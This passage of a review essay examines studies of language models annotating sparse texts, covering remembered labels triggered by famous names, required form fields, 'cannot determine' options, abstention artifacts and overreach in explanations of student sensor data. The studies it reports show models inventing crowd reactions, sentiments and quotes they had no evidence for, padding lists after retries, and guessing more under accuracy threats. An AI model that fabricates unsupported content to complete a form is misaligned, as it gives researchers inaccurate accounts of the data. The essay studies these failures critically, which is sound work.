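| Age | 14.9 | 16.8 | 23.1 | 27.4 |
| Country | 6.8 | 11.0 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

For occupation, the threat added 8.7 points and the bonus 12.4, and both increases also appeared in the held-out figures. The bonus result is unsurprising, since the sentence rewards this behavior. The threat is more worrying because it sounds like good practice. It mentions accuracy but doesn't say that an expert would also have answered "cannot determine", and a model that treats accuracy as agreement with the facts will do better by using its memory. The scoring argument applies here too, except that the incentive is now in the prompt. The extra labels were also nearly all true (603 of 617 under the threat), so a fact check would miss them too.

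Claude and Gemini stayed at or below 0.1 points throughout, as did all three models on the contradicting texts. Wang and Song tried one wording of each incentive, so the effect sizes may not hold for other wordings.

### Leadership ratings from a hobby and a name

The next experiment presented the texts as notes about job applicants. A sparse note said only that the applicant enjoys baking bread and has adopted a rescue dog called Biscuit. Besides the usual labels, the model had to rate the applicant's suitability for a senior leadership role from 1 to 10, "based only on the note". This field had no escape value.

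With unknown names and no evidence to go on, Claude gave almost everyone a 5, which amounts to abstaining. Gemini gave almost everyone the minimum, averaging 1.08, and GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 4.70. A famous name raised the average by 0.28 points for Gemini and 0.22 for GPT-5.6 Luna, and left Claude's unchanged. Only Gemini's increase passed the held-out test. GPT-5.6 Luna's held-out estimate was 0.15 points (corrected p = 0.14), making it the only one of the 30 predictions to fail.

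An irrelevant sentence could have a similar effect. When the note said the applicant had once briefly met a celebrity at an airport, GPT-5.6 Luna's rating rose by 0.19 points on sparse notes and fell by 0.25 on detailed ones. The sentence also raised the model's estimate of the applicant's income on detailed notes, even though those notes described the income as modest.

These shifts are small on a ten-point scale, and an average can't show whether many applicants gained a little or a few gained a lot. Gemini never gave a remembered occupation, yet famous names still affected its ratings, so a lack of errors on labels with an escape value is weak evidence that a model will avoid errors in fields without one.

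Models show little restraint in open-ended writing. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a user and set tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims about the user went beyond the facts and any one-step inference from them. A Gemini model and a Claude model had the lowest rates. The tasks partly required invention, since three facts about a user are not enough to describe their apartment. Rates ranged from 27% on the most concrete task to 59% on the most imaginative.

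### The exception for gender

All three models inferred gender from names in stories that did not state it, including synthetic names of people who do not exist. Across all names, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly abstained 67.7% of the time, Claude 86.3% and Gemini 93.4%. The accuracy threat lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's rate to 49.8%. Fame had no consistent effect, as Claude abstained less often for celebrities than for synthetic names and Gemini abstained more often. Wang and Song excluded gender from their main measure because "Sheryl" suggests a woman whichever Sheryl the text is about.

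Names do carry information about gender. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), GPT models working only from the names on 263 X profiles got gender right 94% of the time but missed people's ages by about ten years on average. Researchers therefore need to decide in their codebook whether "Sheryl" clearly implies a woman. Wang and Song decided that it does not, and a researcher who decides otherwise would count many of these labels as correct.

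Inferring gender from a name fails when both men and women use the name. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested three language models and two traditional tools on Chinese given names written in Latin letters. For the most ambiguous names, the expected accuracy of every tool was between 51% and 52%, close to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Unknown" for 91.8% of the full set, which deliberately included a high share of ambiguous names.

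Abstaining can also distort results if the researcher drops the unlabeled cases. Pipal and colleagues also had the models infer the race of about 20,000 North Carolina voters from their names and compared the answers with what the voters had reported. Haiku labeled about half of them. It answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters, so Black voters looked younger in the labeled half. White voters there appeared to be about 10 years older than Black voters on average, when the true gap was 4.3 years. Most of the excess came from which voters Haiku had left unlabeled. A researcher who accepts "cannot determine" as an answer should therefore report which cases received it.

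### Reminders and masks

Two of the three safeguards Wang and Song tested, a reminder and name masking, each reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's remembered labels to zero. The reminder is a two-sentence note that the person in the text may share a name with a public figure, that they "are not that figure", and that only the text counts. Name masking replaces the name with a placeholder before the text is given to the model.

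The reminder is easy to add but has two drawbacks. It was true throughout the audit because every story was about an invented person, but it would often be false in a collection of news reports or fan posts. The audit did not test a version that leaves the person's identity open. The reminder also lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7% in texts where pronouns indicated the gender. Wang and Song attribute the drop to excessive caution, but wrongful abstentions rose only from 8.0% to 11.2%. If both figures describe the same texts, more than half of the drop must come from additional wrong answers.

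Masking had the opposite effect on gender. Without names to interfere, all three models identified it correctly from the pronouns every time. Masking's success against remembered labels is more limited evidence, because once a placeholder replaces the name, the celebrity's story and the control's story are the same text, so no difference between them can remain. Masking still needs to be tested on ordinary writing, where other details may reveal who a person is. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), which describes masking names throughout a training corpus, gives the example of a sentence about the 44th president of the world's most powerful country. The sentence contains no name, but any model with knowledge of the person can still identify him.

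Software also has to find the names first. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected over 12,000 real names that are one letter away from a place, company, mineral or similar term, such as "Albanir", which resembles "Albania". In two-sentence texts, 12 language models found 20% to 40% fewer of these names than of common ones. Missing these names is a serious problem for privacy, but it matters less for remembered labels, because a model is unlikely to know much about people with very rare names.

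Researchers in finance have used masking for longer, to stop models from "predicting" share prices that were already in their training data, and they disagree about whether it makes results worse. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023), removing company names from headlines improved a trading strategy based on GPT-3.5's sentiment labels, apparently because the names had interfered with the labeling. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse with newer models. Scores from unmasked earnings calls predicted credit downgrades better than scores from masked ones, even for calls that took place after the model's training data ended. The paper points out that 10,000 layoffs mean something different at a failing retailer than at a profitable technology firm. A codebook confined to the text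 would exclude that distinction anyway, because it rests on outside knowledge. But the masking also removed numbers, which are part of the text, and restoring them recovered much of the lost accuracy. This is a reason to mask names but keep numbers when labeling.

Researchers can replace a real name with an invented one instead of a placeholder. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) reports that changing only the politician's name in political sentences changed the sentiment labels in every model tested, and that plausible invented names reduced the problem. An invented name keeps the sentence natural but still suggests a gender.

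Wang and Song's last safeguard is a paired check. The researcher labels each text twice, masked and unmasked, flags any disagreement and keeps the masked label. This flagged 12.5% of items for GPT-5.6 Luna, 6.3% for Claude and 1.6% for Gemini, with false alarms on at most 1% of texts that did support a label. GPT-5.6 Luna's overall accuracy rose from 96.5% to 99.9%. However, keeping the masked label at every disagreement gives the same labels as masking every text, so the improvement comes from masking alone. The unmasked query is still useful for diagnosis, because a high rate of disagreement shows that names are influencing the labels, though not how. Claude gave no remembered labels, so its flags probably come mostly from gender.

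### One model, famous people, template stories

The main effect on factual labels appeared in only one of the three models, Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Luna as the fast, lowest-cost model in a series whose flagship, Sol, was not in the audit. People labeling a million posts may choose a model for its low cost, so the result matters in practice, but it is not a general rate for current models.

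Each prompt ran only once, so the 17 points could mean that about one celebrity in six triggers the label every time, or that every celebrity triggers it about one time in six. Running each text several times and checking whether the labels differ would catch many of the errors in the second case but none in the first.

The stories are a few stylised English sentences about people whom millions have looked up. Real posts are messier, and most are about people no model has learned about. The audit suggests that models won't add remembered facts about those people but may still guess their gender. Guesses about strangers can also follow stereotypes. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested six "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of options and return a probability for each. The test included 570 questions about which of two people fits a gender stereotype, with texts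 that do not contain the answer. Although "unknown" was an option, the models named a person on 0% to 61% of the questions, depending on the model, and when they did, they mostly picked the one who fitted the stereotype. The model with the 61% rate, IBM's granite-switch, named a person only 9% of the time when Havinga put the same questions to it through its ordinary text interface.

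## Controlled experiments on prompts: required fields, "cannot tell" options and instructions

In Havinga's results, granite-switch named a person far more often when choosing from a fixed list than when answering in ordinary text, which suggests that the answer format causes some of the invention. To find out how much, a researcher has to change only the format and keep the text and the question the same. Usman (2026) did this with thirteen models in *PhantomFill*.

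### One post, three formats

The main test uses 40 made-up social media posts on subjects such as health claims, city policy and consumer products. Each post has engagement counts, for example 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no reply text. The model has to describe how people reacted.

Every model answered in three formats. The first was two to four sentences of prose. The second was a JSON form (named fields that software can read) in which every field allowed an escape value, such as "insufficient_evidence" or a blank. The third was a form that required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote, with no escape value allowed. The table shows how often each model described a reaction it had no evidence for.

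| Model | Prose (%) | Form with escape values (%) | Form with required fields (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100 | 98–100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 shows this most clearly. When answering in prose, it almost always noted that there was no reply data, but when it had to fill in the form, it invented a reaction in all 40 trials. For instance, it reported "mixed" opinion and listed three themes from replies it had not been given.

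Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination, but only GPT-5.5's results clearly support this. The nine open-weight models (0.8 to 26 billion parameters) invented a reaction in 91% of their prose answers on average, so requiring a form could not raise the rate much. Sonnet invented reactions slightly less often on the forms than in prose.

The 100% figures also follow partly from the scoring. The required form has no "cannot tell" option for sentiment, so a model that completes it counts as inventing, and a model can avoid this only by breaking the form. The figures are still the relevant ones for a researcher whose codebook has no such option, because those labels will go into the dataset.

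Adding escape values to the required form made Haiku's results worse. Without them, Haiku refused the form in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it could not fill in the fields honestly. With them, it stopped refusing and invented a reaction 58% of the time. Perhaps the escape values made the form look like one it could reasonably complete.

The study has one author and small samples. With 40 trials, a measured rate of 100% is compatible with a true rate of about 91%. A language model judged the prose answers, and it agreed with a second judge 93% of the time. Usman reached the four commercial models through their vendors' coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. He argues that such instructions could only weaken the effect, but they might equally strengthen it by encouraging a model to finish the task.

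The models are also getting old. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B date from 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced the commercial models. Newer models may do better with escape values, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did in Wang and Song's audit.

### Fixed lists, free text and minimum counts

Usman's second test uses 20 customer support tickets. Each includes details such as call length, priority and number of earlier contacts, but the message field contains only "call audio not transcribed". The form asks for the customer's sentiment, the main complaints and a representative quote. GPT-5.5 again invented content in 100% of trials with required fields and in 0% when it answered in prose or had escape values.

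The invention was not spread evenly over the required form. GPT-5.5 made up a sentiment in all 20 trials, typically "frustrated", on the strength of a high priority and three earlier contacts. It made up complaints in three trials and a quote in none, writing "no quote available" instead. (In the abstract, Usman writes that GPT-5.5 quoted customers it never heard, which these counts contradict.)

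His explanation is that a free-text field, unlike a fixed list, has room for a disclaimer. This is plausible, and it gives form designers an easy rule, which is to look for required fixed-list fields without an option such as "cannot tell". But the fields also differ in how easy they are to guess. A customer making contact for the third time about an urgent problem is fairly likely to be frustrated, but the ticket contains no clue to the customer's words. Testing the sentiment field both as a fixed list and as free text would separate the two explanations.

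The Claude models invented nothing about the customers in any format, even though Sonnet had invented the crowd's reaction 90% of the time. Usman suggests that safety training discourages attributing words to an individual more than it discourages summarising a crowd. A simpler explanation may be that the ticket includes an explicit statement that its content is missing, while the post just has no replies. Sparse texts seldom include such a statement, so the crowd test is probably the better guide to how models annotate them.

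On the required ticket form, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose all 20 times. Opus returned valid JSON with its own fields, which gave the status as "insufficient_data" and a reason. When a transcript was present, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals were not due to general caution.

Software that expects a completed form treats an honest refusal as an error, and many programs then send the reply back with the error message and ask again. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) measured how such retries affect lists that are too short. Their preregistered study had eight open-weight models extract items from 558 real documents, including emails, receipts and job ads, each with a known number of relevant items. Among Qwen3.5-9B's replies with fewer items than the form's stated minimum, the share listing more items than the document contained rose from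 10.0% to 69.0% after one automatic retry. A retry could plausibly turn refusals into invented answers too, but nobody has run the same test on them.

Setting a minimum number of items makes more lists too long, even without a retry. When a form stated a minimum of three or five items and the document contained fewer, 55.4% of lists were too long, compared with 34.5% when the form gave no number. When software enforced the minimum, the figure was 90.1%. One email contained a single request, and Qwen3.5-9B filled the remaining places with a sentence that was not a request and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

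Most of this padding was copied or closely paraphrased from the document, so a check that each entry occurs there would miss almost half of the extra entries. Similarly, a quotation in a rationale can be genuine but have no bearing on the label. Qwen3.5-9B padded more with its reasoning switched on, although the shortfall came up in its reasoning in nearly nine out of ten padded cases.

Some prompts explicitly require the model to guess. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting information from images, uses a prompt that tells the model what to do when it cannot extract a required field. The model should use the form's default value or, if there is none, the first value on the permitted list. This keeps the output valid, but if a sentiment field had no default and its list began with "positive", the model would label every post that expressed no sentiment as positive. Valid output is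 also weak evidence that the values are correct. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), models that followed the required structure more than 97% of the time still got 17% to 31% of the values wrong.

### When models ignore the escape value

In the main test, the open-weight models invented a reaction in 60% to 100% of trials, even though the form included an escape value that let them decline. To rule out trouble producing that value as the cause, Usman tested five open-weight models with constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the form. They invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape value and in 100% with one.

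In about 200 trials with escape values, no model used one for sentiment, themes or the sample reaction. Models did use one 12 times for the fourth field, which asked how controversial the post was. In a typical case, the model labeled the reaction "positive", listed three themes, made up a quote and then answered "insufficient_evidence" for controversy. Usman infers that the models avoid the option where using it would mean giving up an answer. This inference assumes a motive, but the models may just be more likely to fill in sentiment and themes because these are very common annotation fields.

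Small models can abstain on a form under other conditions. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with constrained decoding. The models first filled in a decision, "answer" or "abstain", then the answer, a confidence score and the reasoning. When none of the supplied passages contained the answer and the prompt included an instruction to abstain in such cases, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. The same Llama and Qwen models had invented the crowd's reaction in every one of Usman's trials with escape values.

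The instruction to abstain does not explain the contrast. Llama and Qwen answered fewer than 4% of the questions even when the prompt told them only to use the supplied context, without telling them to abstain. The contrast may instead come from the separate decision field, the context-only rule or the kind of question. Setiawan asked for facts such as the name of a singer, and a missing name is probably easier to notice than a missing mood. The experiments can't show which of these matters most, but a decision field is easy to add.

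The instruction to abstain also lowered the share of questions answered when the passages did contain the answer, from 91.7% to 79.3%. Slightly under half of the lost answers had been correct.

Setiawan's main result instead concerns passages that someone has altered to support a wrong answer. Under the same instruction, the models answered 41.6% of the questions about these passages, and 63% of their answers repeated the planted error. These results are failures for a system that should give true answers. In annotation, however, the label should follow the text even when the text is mistaken, so repeating the planted name would be correct. About a third of the answers matched neither the planted name nor the true one, and those would be errors in annotation too.

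In Barali and Paudel's experiments, open-weight models also used an escape value, though inconsistently. When software enforced a minimum number of entries, permitting "N/A" reduced the share of padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0%. The effect was larger for documents that contained no relevant item. With an enforced minimum of one, the models listed an item in 82.4% of these cases, and permitting "N/A" cut this to 30.0%, a little below the rate with no minimum. The two smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, padded more than 80% of their lists even with "N/A" available.

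Older models often fail to choose a "cannot tell" option on medical questions. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, replaced the correct option in 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38.2% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 36.8%, Mistral-7B 23.8%, GPT-5 19.2% and Llama 3 8B 15.6%. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and the other four in 2024.

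The design does not quite match the conclusion about missing clinical information, because the researchers removed the right answer from the options but left the facts of the case intact. A model that works out the diagnosis has enough information but no correct option to choose, so "none of these" would describe the situation better. This may have lowered all five rates.

GPT-5's lower confidence at least signaled that something was wrong. Its average stated confidence in this test was 69%, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, and it gave a wrong answer with high confidence in 18.6% of cases, compared with 42.8%. The researchers also added warnings to the unaltered questions, for example that some clinical details might be incomplete, but these barely changed accuracy or confidence. The researchers treat this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but nothing was missing from those questions,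 so ignoring the warnings was reasonable.

### When "Unknown" attracts too many answers

An escape value can also lead models to abstain on questions they could have answered. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 1,000 logic puzzles, each with a set of facts that settles whether a given conclusion is true or false. The models answered once with only "True" and "False" as options and once with "Unknown" added.

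With the extra option, the models answered "Unknown" to 34.5% of the puzzles, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. On a separate set of undetermined puzzles, they chose it 85.1% of the time, so they were not choosing it blindly. On four-option exam questions, adding "Unknown" made little difference, and no model chose it for more than 7.4% of the questions in any dataset.

Some of these abstentions may have been honest, because a model can fail to solve a solvable puzzle. To check, the team went back to the puzzles the models had abstained on and made them choose between true and false. They were right about 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share *a* of these puzzles and guesses on the rest:

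a + (1 − a)/2 = 0.66, so a = 0.32

By this estimate, the models could have solved about a third of the puzzles on which they abstained. The true share may be even lower, because the follow-up prompt also told them to "pay more attention and avoid mistakes" and assured them that the puzzle was solvable.

When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word ("Triangular" or "Cerulean"), models chose it nearly as often as they had chosen "Unknown". They conclude that the presence of an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option means. But the instruction still asked whether the statement was true, false or undetermined, so a model could have inferred that the unrelated word stood for "undetermined". In one response, the model explicitly used "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. A better control would also remove "undetermined" from the instruction.

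The percentages may not apply to the public versions of these models. The team used a partner company's own copies, which it says perform very differently from the public versions.

Even so, the study shows why an abstention rate means little by itself. Suppose the model labels 1,000 posts, 200 of which contain no information on the topic, and abstains at the rates Ling and colleagues measured. It would answer "cannot determine" correctly for about 170 of those 200 posts and wrongly for about 276 of the other 800. More than 60% of its abstentions would be mistakes, although it is much more likely to abstain on a post that lacks the information than on one that has it.

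A test with only unanswerable items cannot reveal this problem. In the medical test with the deleted answers, a program that always chose "insufficient information" would have scored 100%. Usman's tickets with transcripts and the logic puzzles with definite answers do provide a check. Researchers who validate a "cannot tell" option need to measure separately how often the model labels texts that don't support a label and how often it abstains on texts that do.

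### What an instruction can do

A short instruction can sharply reduce invention if the answer format allows the model to follow it. Mohammadi (2026) tested this in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, using three-part questions and reference material that covered all, some or only one of the parts. In one scenario, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires and whether a 70% average is enough. The material might answer only the first two parts. Some of the incomplete materials also contain a trap, a fact that seems to imply an answer to a part they don't cover.

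Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B each answered 30 cases five times, and a judge model assessed every part of every answer. When the prompt only introduced the material as reference, Haiku made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material did not cover, and Llama about 90%.

Mohammadi then added two sentences to the prompt (the paper counts them as one). The first is "Answer only from the reference material above." The second is an instruction to point out any part that the material does not cover instead of answering it from the model's own knowledge. The rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama. Llama also withheld answers to 7% of the parts that the material did cover, up from 1%, while Haiku showed no such increase.

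The size of the drop partly reflects how vague the first prompt was. It did not rule out general knowledge, and an adviser who adds some is not obviously doing anything wrong. Mohammadi points out that the higher rates show what the models do without guidance, not that they are unable to leave such knowledge out.

The remaining errors were subtler. Models often overstated the material, turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a flat requirement of 6.5. Describing a mildly negative post as furious in a rationale would be the same mistake. These errors are hard to count. With Haiku as the judge, 2% of Haiku's answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's contained an added claim. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the rates for the same answers were 17% and 19%. The result for uncovered parts held up much better, at 2% and 9% under the stricter judge. One person produced all 30 cases,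 the scoring rules and the human labels, so this is only a promising pilot.

Usman found a similar benefit in prose but almost none on the required form. His instruction told the model not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data. It cut invention from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the prose task. On the required form, it changed nothing for GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or the two Gemma 4 models. Phi-4's invention rate fell from 100% to 0% because it left every field blank, and Opus mostly avoided inventing with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials in this test, so the true rate behind a measured 100% could be as low as 72%.

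Usman concludes that the required form overrides the instruction, but a model could not obey both, because the form had no permitted sentiment that meant "no data". Mohammadi's models were free to write that the material did not cover a question. A more useful test would combine the instruction with "cannot tell" options, but Usman does not report one. Setiawan's experiment comes closest, and the combination worked well there on factual questions with missing evidence.

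Text inside the form can also interfere with the prompt. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, had models sort 48 short workplace messages into four categories with meaningless names, so that they had to rely on the definitions. In one condition, the prompt gave the correct definitions, but the form's field descriptions gave them in the wrong order. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 73%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 52.5% to 7%, while GPT-5.4 was unaffected. A leftover note in a field description, such as "choose the closest topic", might therefore undermine a prompt that permits abstention. Wang and Song found that threats about accuracy can also undermine such a prompt with GPT-5.6 Luna.

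Other researchers have tried to back up the instruction with an automatic check. The composite system in Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tells the model to abstain when evidence is insufficient and also puts its answers through a gate. The gate combines three measures, each between 0 and 1. A is the agreement among three answers to the same question, P is the overlap between the answers to the original question and a rephrased one, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text:

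S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

The system withholds any answer with S above 0.55. Hintsanen tested it on 50 questions, 40 of which called for abstention because the evidence was missing or contradictory. The table shows the share of all 50 questions that each model wrongly answered.

| Model | No safeguard (%) | Instruction only (%) | Gate only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
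| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 | 6 | 24 | 4 |

For the two GPT-4o models, adding the gate did not improve on the instruction alone, and for GPT-3.5-turbo the difference was one question. The instruction also made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstain on one of the ten answerable questions, and the combined system made the same error. In a further test with 100 questions and no source text, GPT-3.5-turbo followed the instruction 62% of the time, and the gate blocked every answer. So the gate can help a model that follows instructions poorly. But all three models are old, and the full system needs about 22 model calls per question.

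The gate is also badly suited to labels, because it favors consistent answers. Suppose a model labels the post "Well, that went great. Again." with the topic "work" every time, however the question is worded. A and P are then both 1, and C is 0 because the post does not contain the word "work". This makes S about 0.33, so the gate lets the label through. Hintsanen saw the same weakness when two sources contradicted each other. The GPT-4o models consistently picked one side, and the gate missed 70% of these errors.

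### A form before and after repair

The table below shows two versions of a form for the example post. The first is made up, but all its parts are common. The second applies the findings on escape values, minimum counts and instructions.

| Part of the form | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Complete every field. Choose the closest label." | "Use only the words of the post. If they do not settle a field, answer 'cannot determine' for that field." |
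| Evidence | At least three quotations | For each field, any number of quotations, including none |
| Sentiment | Positive, negative, neutral | Positive, negative, neutral, ambiguous, cannot determine |
| Target | Required text | Text, or "cannot determine" |
| Topic | Work, sport, politics, transport | First, "Does the post indicate a topic?" (yes or no); then the same list plus "other" and "cannot determine" |
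| Reason | A detailed explanation of every label | One sentence on how the quotations support the label; blank if there is no label |

A model could plausibly complete the two versions as follows.

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "Well"; "that went great"; "Again" | Sentiment: "great", "Again". Target: "that". Topic: none |
| Sentiment | Negative | Negative |
| Target | A team meeting | An unnamed event |
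| Topic | Work | Topic indicated: no. Cannot determine |
| Reason | "The writer is frustrated after another failed meeting." | "The clipped 'Again' after 'great' suggests sarcasm about a repeated disappointment." |

The two versions differ in every field except sentiment. The first version's quotations are all genuine, but none of them supports "work".

"Ambiguous" is for posts that fit two readings, and "other" is for posts with a clear topic that isn't on the list, such as gardening. Without "other", no option would fit those posts, as happened with the medical questions.

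The yes-or-no question before the topic is adapted from Setiawan's decision field. It also makes some errors easy to find, since software can flag any record with a "no" followed by a topic.

It is less clear where the reason should go. Lin found that requiring a reason before the label raised accuracy by 15 to 24 percentage points in models that had room to improve. But every message in that test had a correct category. When a post gives no sign of its topic, a required reason gives the model another place to invent a meeting, and the model may then choose a topic to match. The repaired form therefore puts quotations first and lets the model leave the reason blank. Testing whether limits on a reason's wording keep invented content out of it requires separate experiments.

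The category definitions should be in the prompt only, so that an outdated copy in the field descriptions can't contradict them. If a reply fails validation, the program should set it aside for a person or repeat the full instruction, because sending back only the error message encourages padding. Barali and Paudel did not test a retry with a reminder that fewer items are acceptable. Putting such a reminder in the original prompt removed the average effect of a stated minimum, but the models then missed 24.3% of the true items, up from 17.0% with no minimum.

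Nobody has tested this form as a whole, and the models in these studies differ so much that a researcher should try it on the model that will do the labeling. A reasonable trial would use 100 posts that indicate a topic and 100 that do not, sorted by human coders before they see any model output. If the model names a topic for 10 of the posts without one and abstains on 30 of the posts with one, the form has replaced invented topics with a larger number of wrong abstentions, and the researcher should revise the instruction before labeling the rest.

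## Controlled experiments on explanations: changing how much evidence the model sees

The obvious remedy for a sparse text is to add information. A model that invents a meeting to explain "Well, that went great. Again." might not do so if it could see the writer's calendar or the rest of the day's posts. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how added information affects explanations in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, using phone records instead of posts. They asked three language models why a student had moved, slept or felt worse than usual on a particular day, and varied how much of the student's record the models saw.

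### Explaining a student's bad day

The records come from three existing datasets on American college students. StudentLife followed 48 students at Dartmouth for a ten-week term. GLOBEM covers 497 students at the University of Washington and CollegeExperience 215 at Dartmouth, each over several years. Sensors logged data such as movement, sleep and phone use, and the students reported their mood from time to time. Zhu and colleagues selected 829 days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. They gave the models the record for each of these days and the two days before it.

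Each record came in three tiers of increasing detail. Tier 1 has activity, sleep and mood, where available. Tier 2 adds signs of phone use and social contact, such as screen time, calls and nearby conversation. Tier 3 adds context such as location and the academic calendar, and in StudentLife it includes the student's own classes and deadlines. Three small models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-5-nano, explained each of the 829 daily records at every tier under two prompts, for a total of 829 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 14,922 explanations.

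Under both prompts, the model must suggest what "may have contributed" to the unusual day without fabricating evidence. The "open" prompt adds only mild reminders, such as to flag weak evidence. The "bounded" prompt requires the model to use only the listed evidence, propose only causes it can trace to the data, treat a blank as missing data rather than a sign that nothing happened, and hedge when the evidence is thin. Most people would type a less careful prompt than the open one, so the experiment may understate how much these requirements improve on a bare question.

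### Epistemic overreach

Zhu and colleagues use "epistemic overreach" for an explanation that implies more than the available evidence can justify, even if the explanation is true. For example, a student who barely moved on Tuesday may have been stressed, but attributing the inactivity to stress is overreach if nothing in the record measures stress. The term also covers excessive confidence about content that has some support.

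It was measured by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer 16 yes-or-no questions, grouped into five dimensions, about each explanation. The table's last column gives the share of questions answered "yes" under the open prompt, as a range over the three datasets. The examples are made up.

| Dimension | Questions | Example of overreach | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 3 | Blaming a deadline because it fell in the same week | 30–39% |
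| Confidence | 3 | Calling a guess "clear" or "likely" | 23–26% |
| Diagnostic inference | 3 | Inferring burnout from a low step count | 17–22% |
| Missing context | 3 | Treating a blank mood entry as a normal mood | 2–4% |
| Temporal inference | 4 | Blaming Tuesday's low mood on an event on Wednesday | Almost none |

The overreach score is the number of "yes" answers divided by 16. In one case, a StudentLife participant had hardly moved all day and had slept almost 14 hours. Given the tier 2 record and the bounded prompt, Llama wrote that the reason could not be determined conclusively, but still suggested interpretations. Claude marked five faults: an unsupported cause, an assumption about context not in the record, overstated certainty, a broad conclusion from a few days, and an inferred condition. The score is therefore 5/16, or 0.31. On a similar day for another student, GPT-5-nano described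 the figures without naming a cause and scored 0.

The score counts kinds of fault rather than invented claims, so one sentence that gives stress as a cause can count as an unsupported cause, an overconfident statement and a psychological inference. An average score also doesn't show what share of explanations had any faults. StudentLife's average of 0.168 under the open prompt means about 2.7 faults per explanation, but some explanations may have had six and others none.

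### More evidence, about the same amount of invention

The table shows the average score for each model, dataset, prompt and tier.

| Model | Dataset | Open, tier 1 | Open, tier 2 | Open, tier 3 | Bounded, tier 1 | Bounded, tier 2 | Bounded, tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | StudentLife | 0.123 | 0.117 | 0.123 | 0.059 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Llama | GLOBEM | 0.123 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.038 | 0.025 |
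| Llama | CollegeExperience | 0.131 | 0.123 | 0.016 | 0.069 | 0.084 | 0.026 |
| Qwen | StudentLife | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.156 | 0.149 | 0.139 |
| Qwen | GLOBEM | 0.177 | 0.143 | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.128 | 0.106 |
| Qwen | CollegeExperience | 0.169 | 0.151 | 0.090 | 0.132 | 0.160 | 0.093 |
| GPT-5-nano | StudentLife | 0.211 | 0.208 | 0.223 | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.088 |
| GPT-5-nano | GLOBEM | 0.193 | 0.213 | 0.215 | 0.064 | 0.087 | 0.089 |
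| GPT-5-nano | CollegeExperience | 0.194 | 0.207 | 0.200 | 0.074 | 0.082 | 0.089 |

Under the open prompt, going from tier 1 to tier 3 lowered the score in five of the nine rows, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one. All three increases were small and came from GPT-5-nano. Zhu and colleagues rightly conclude that richer evidence does not reliably reduce overreach, although it did reduce overreach for Qwen.

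Llama has the largest drops, from 0.123 to 0.016 on GLOBEM and from 0.131 to 0.016 on CollegeExperience. Zhu and colleagues describe Llama as more conservative than the other models. But none of the 16 questions covers whether the reply explained anything, so a reply that only restates the figures also scores close to zero. A model with 3 billion parameters may give such replies when the record is long.

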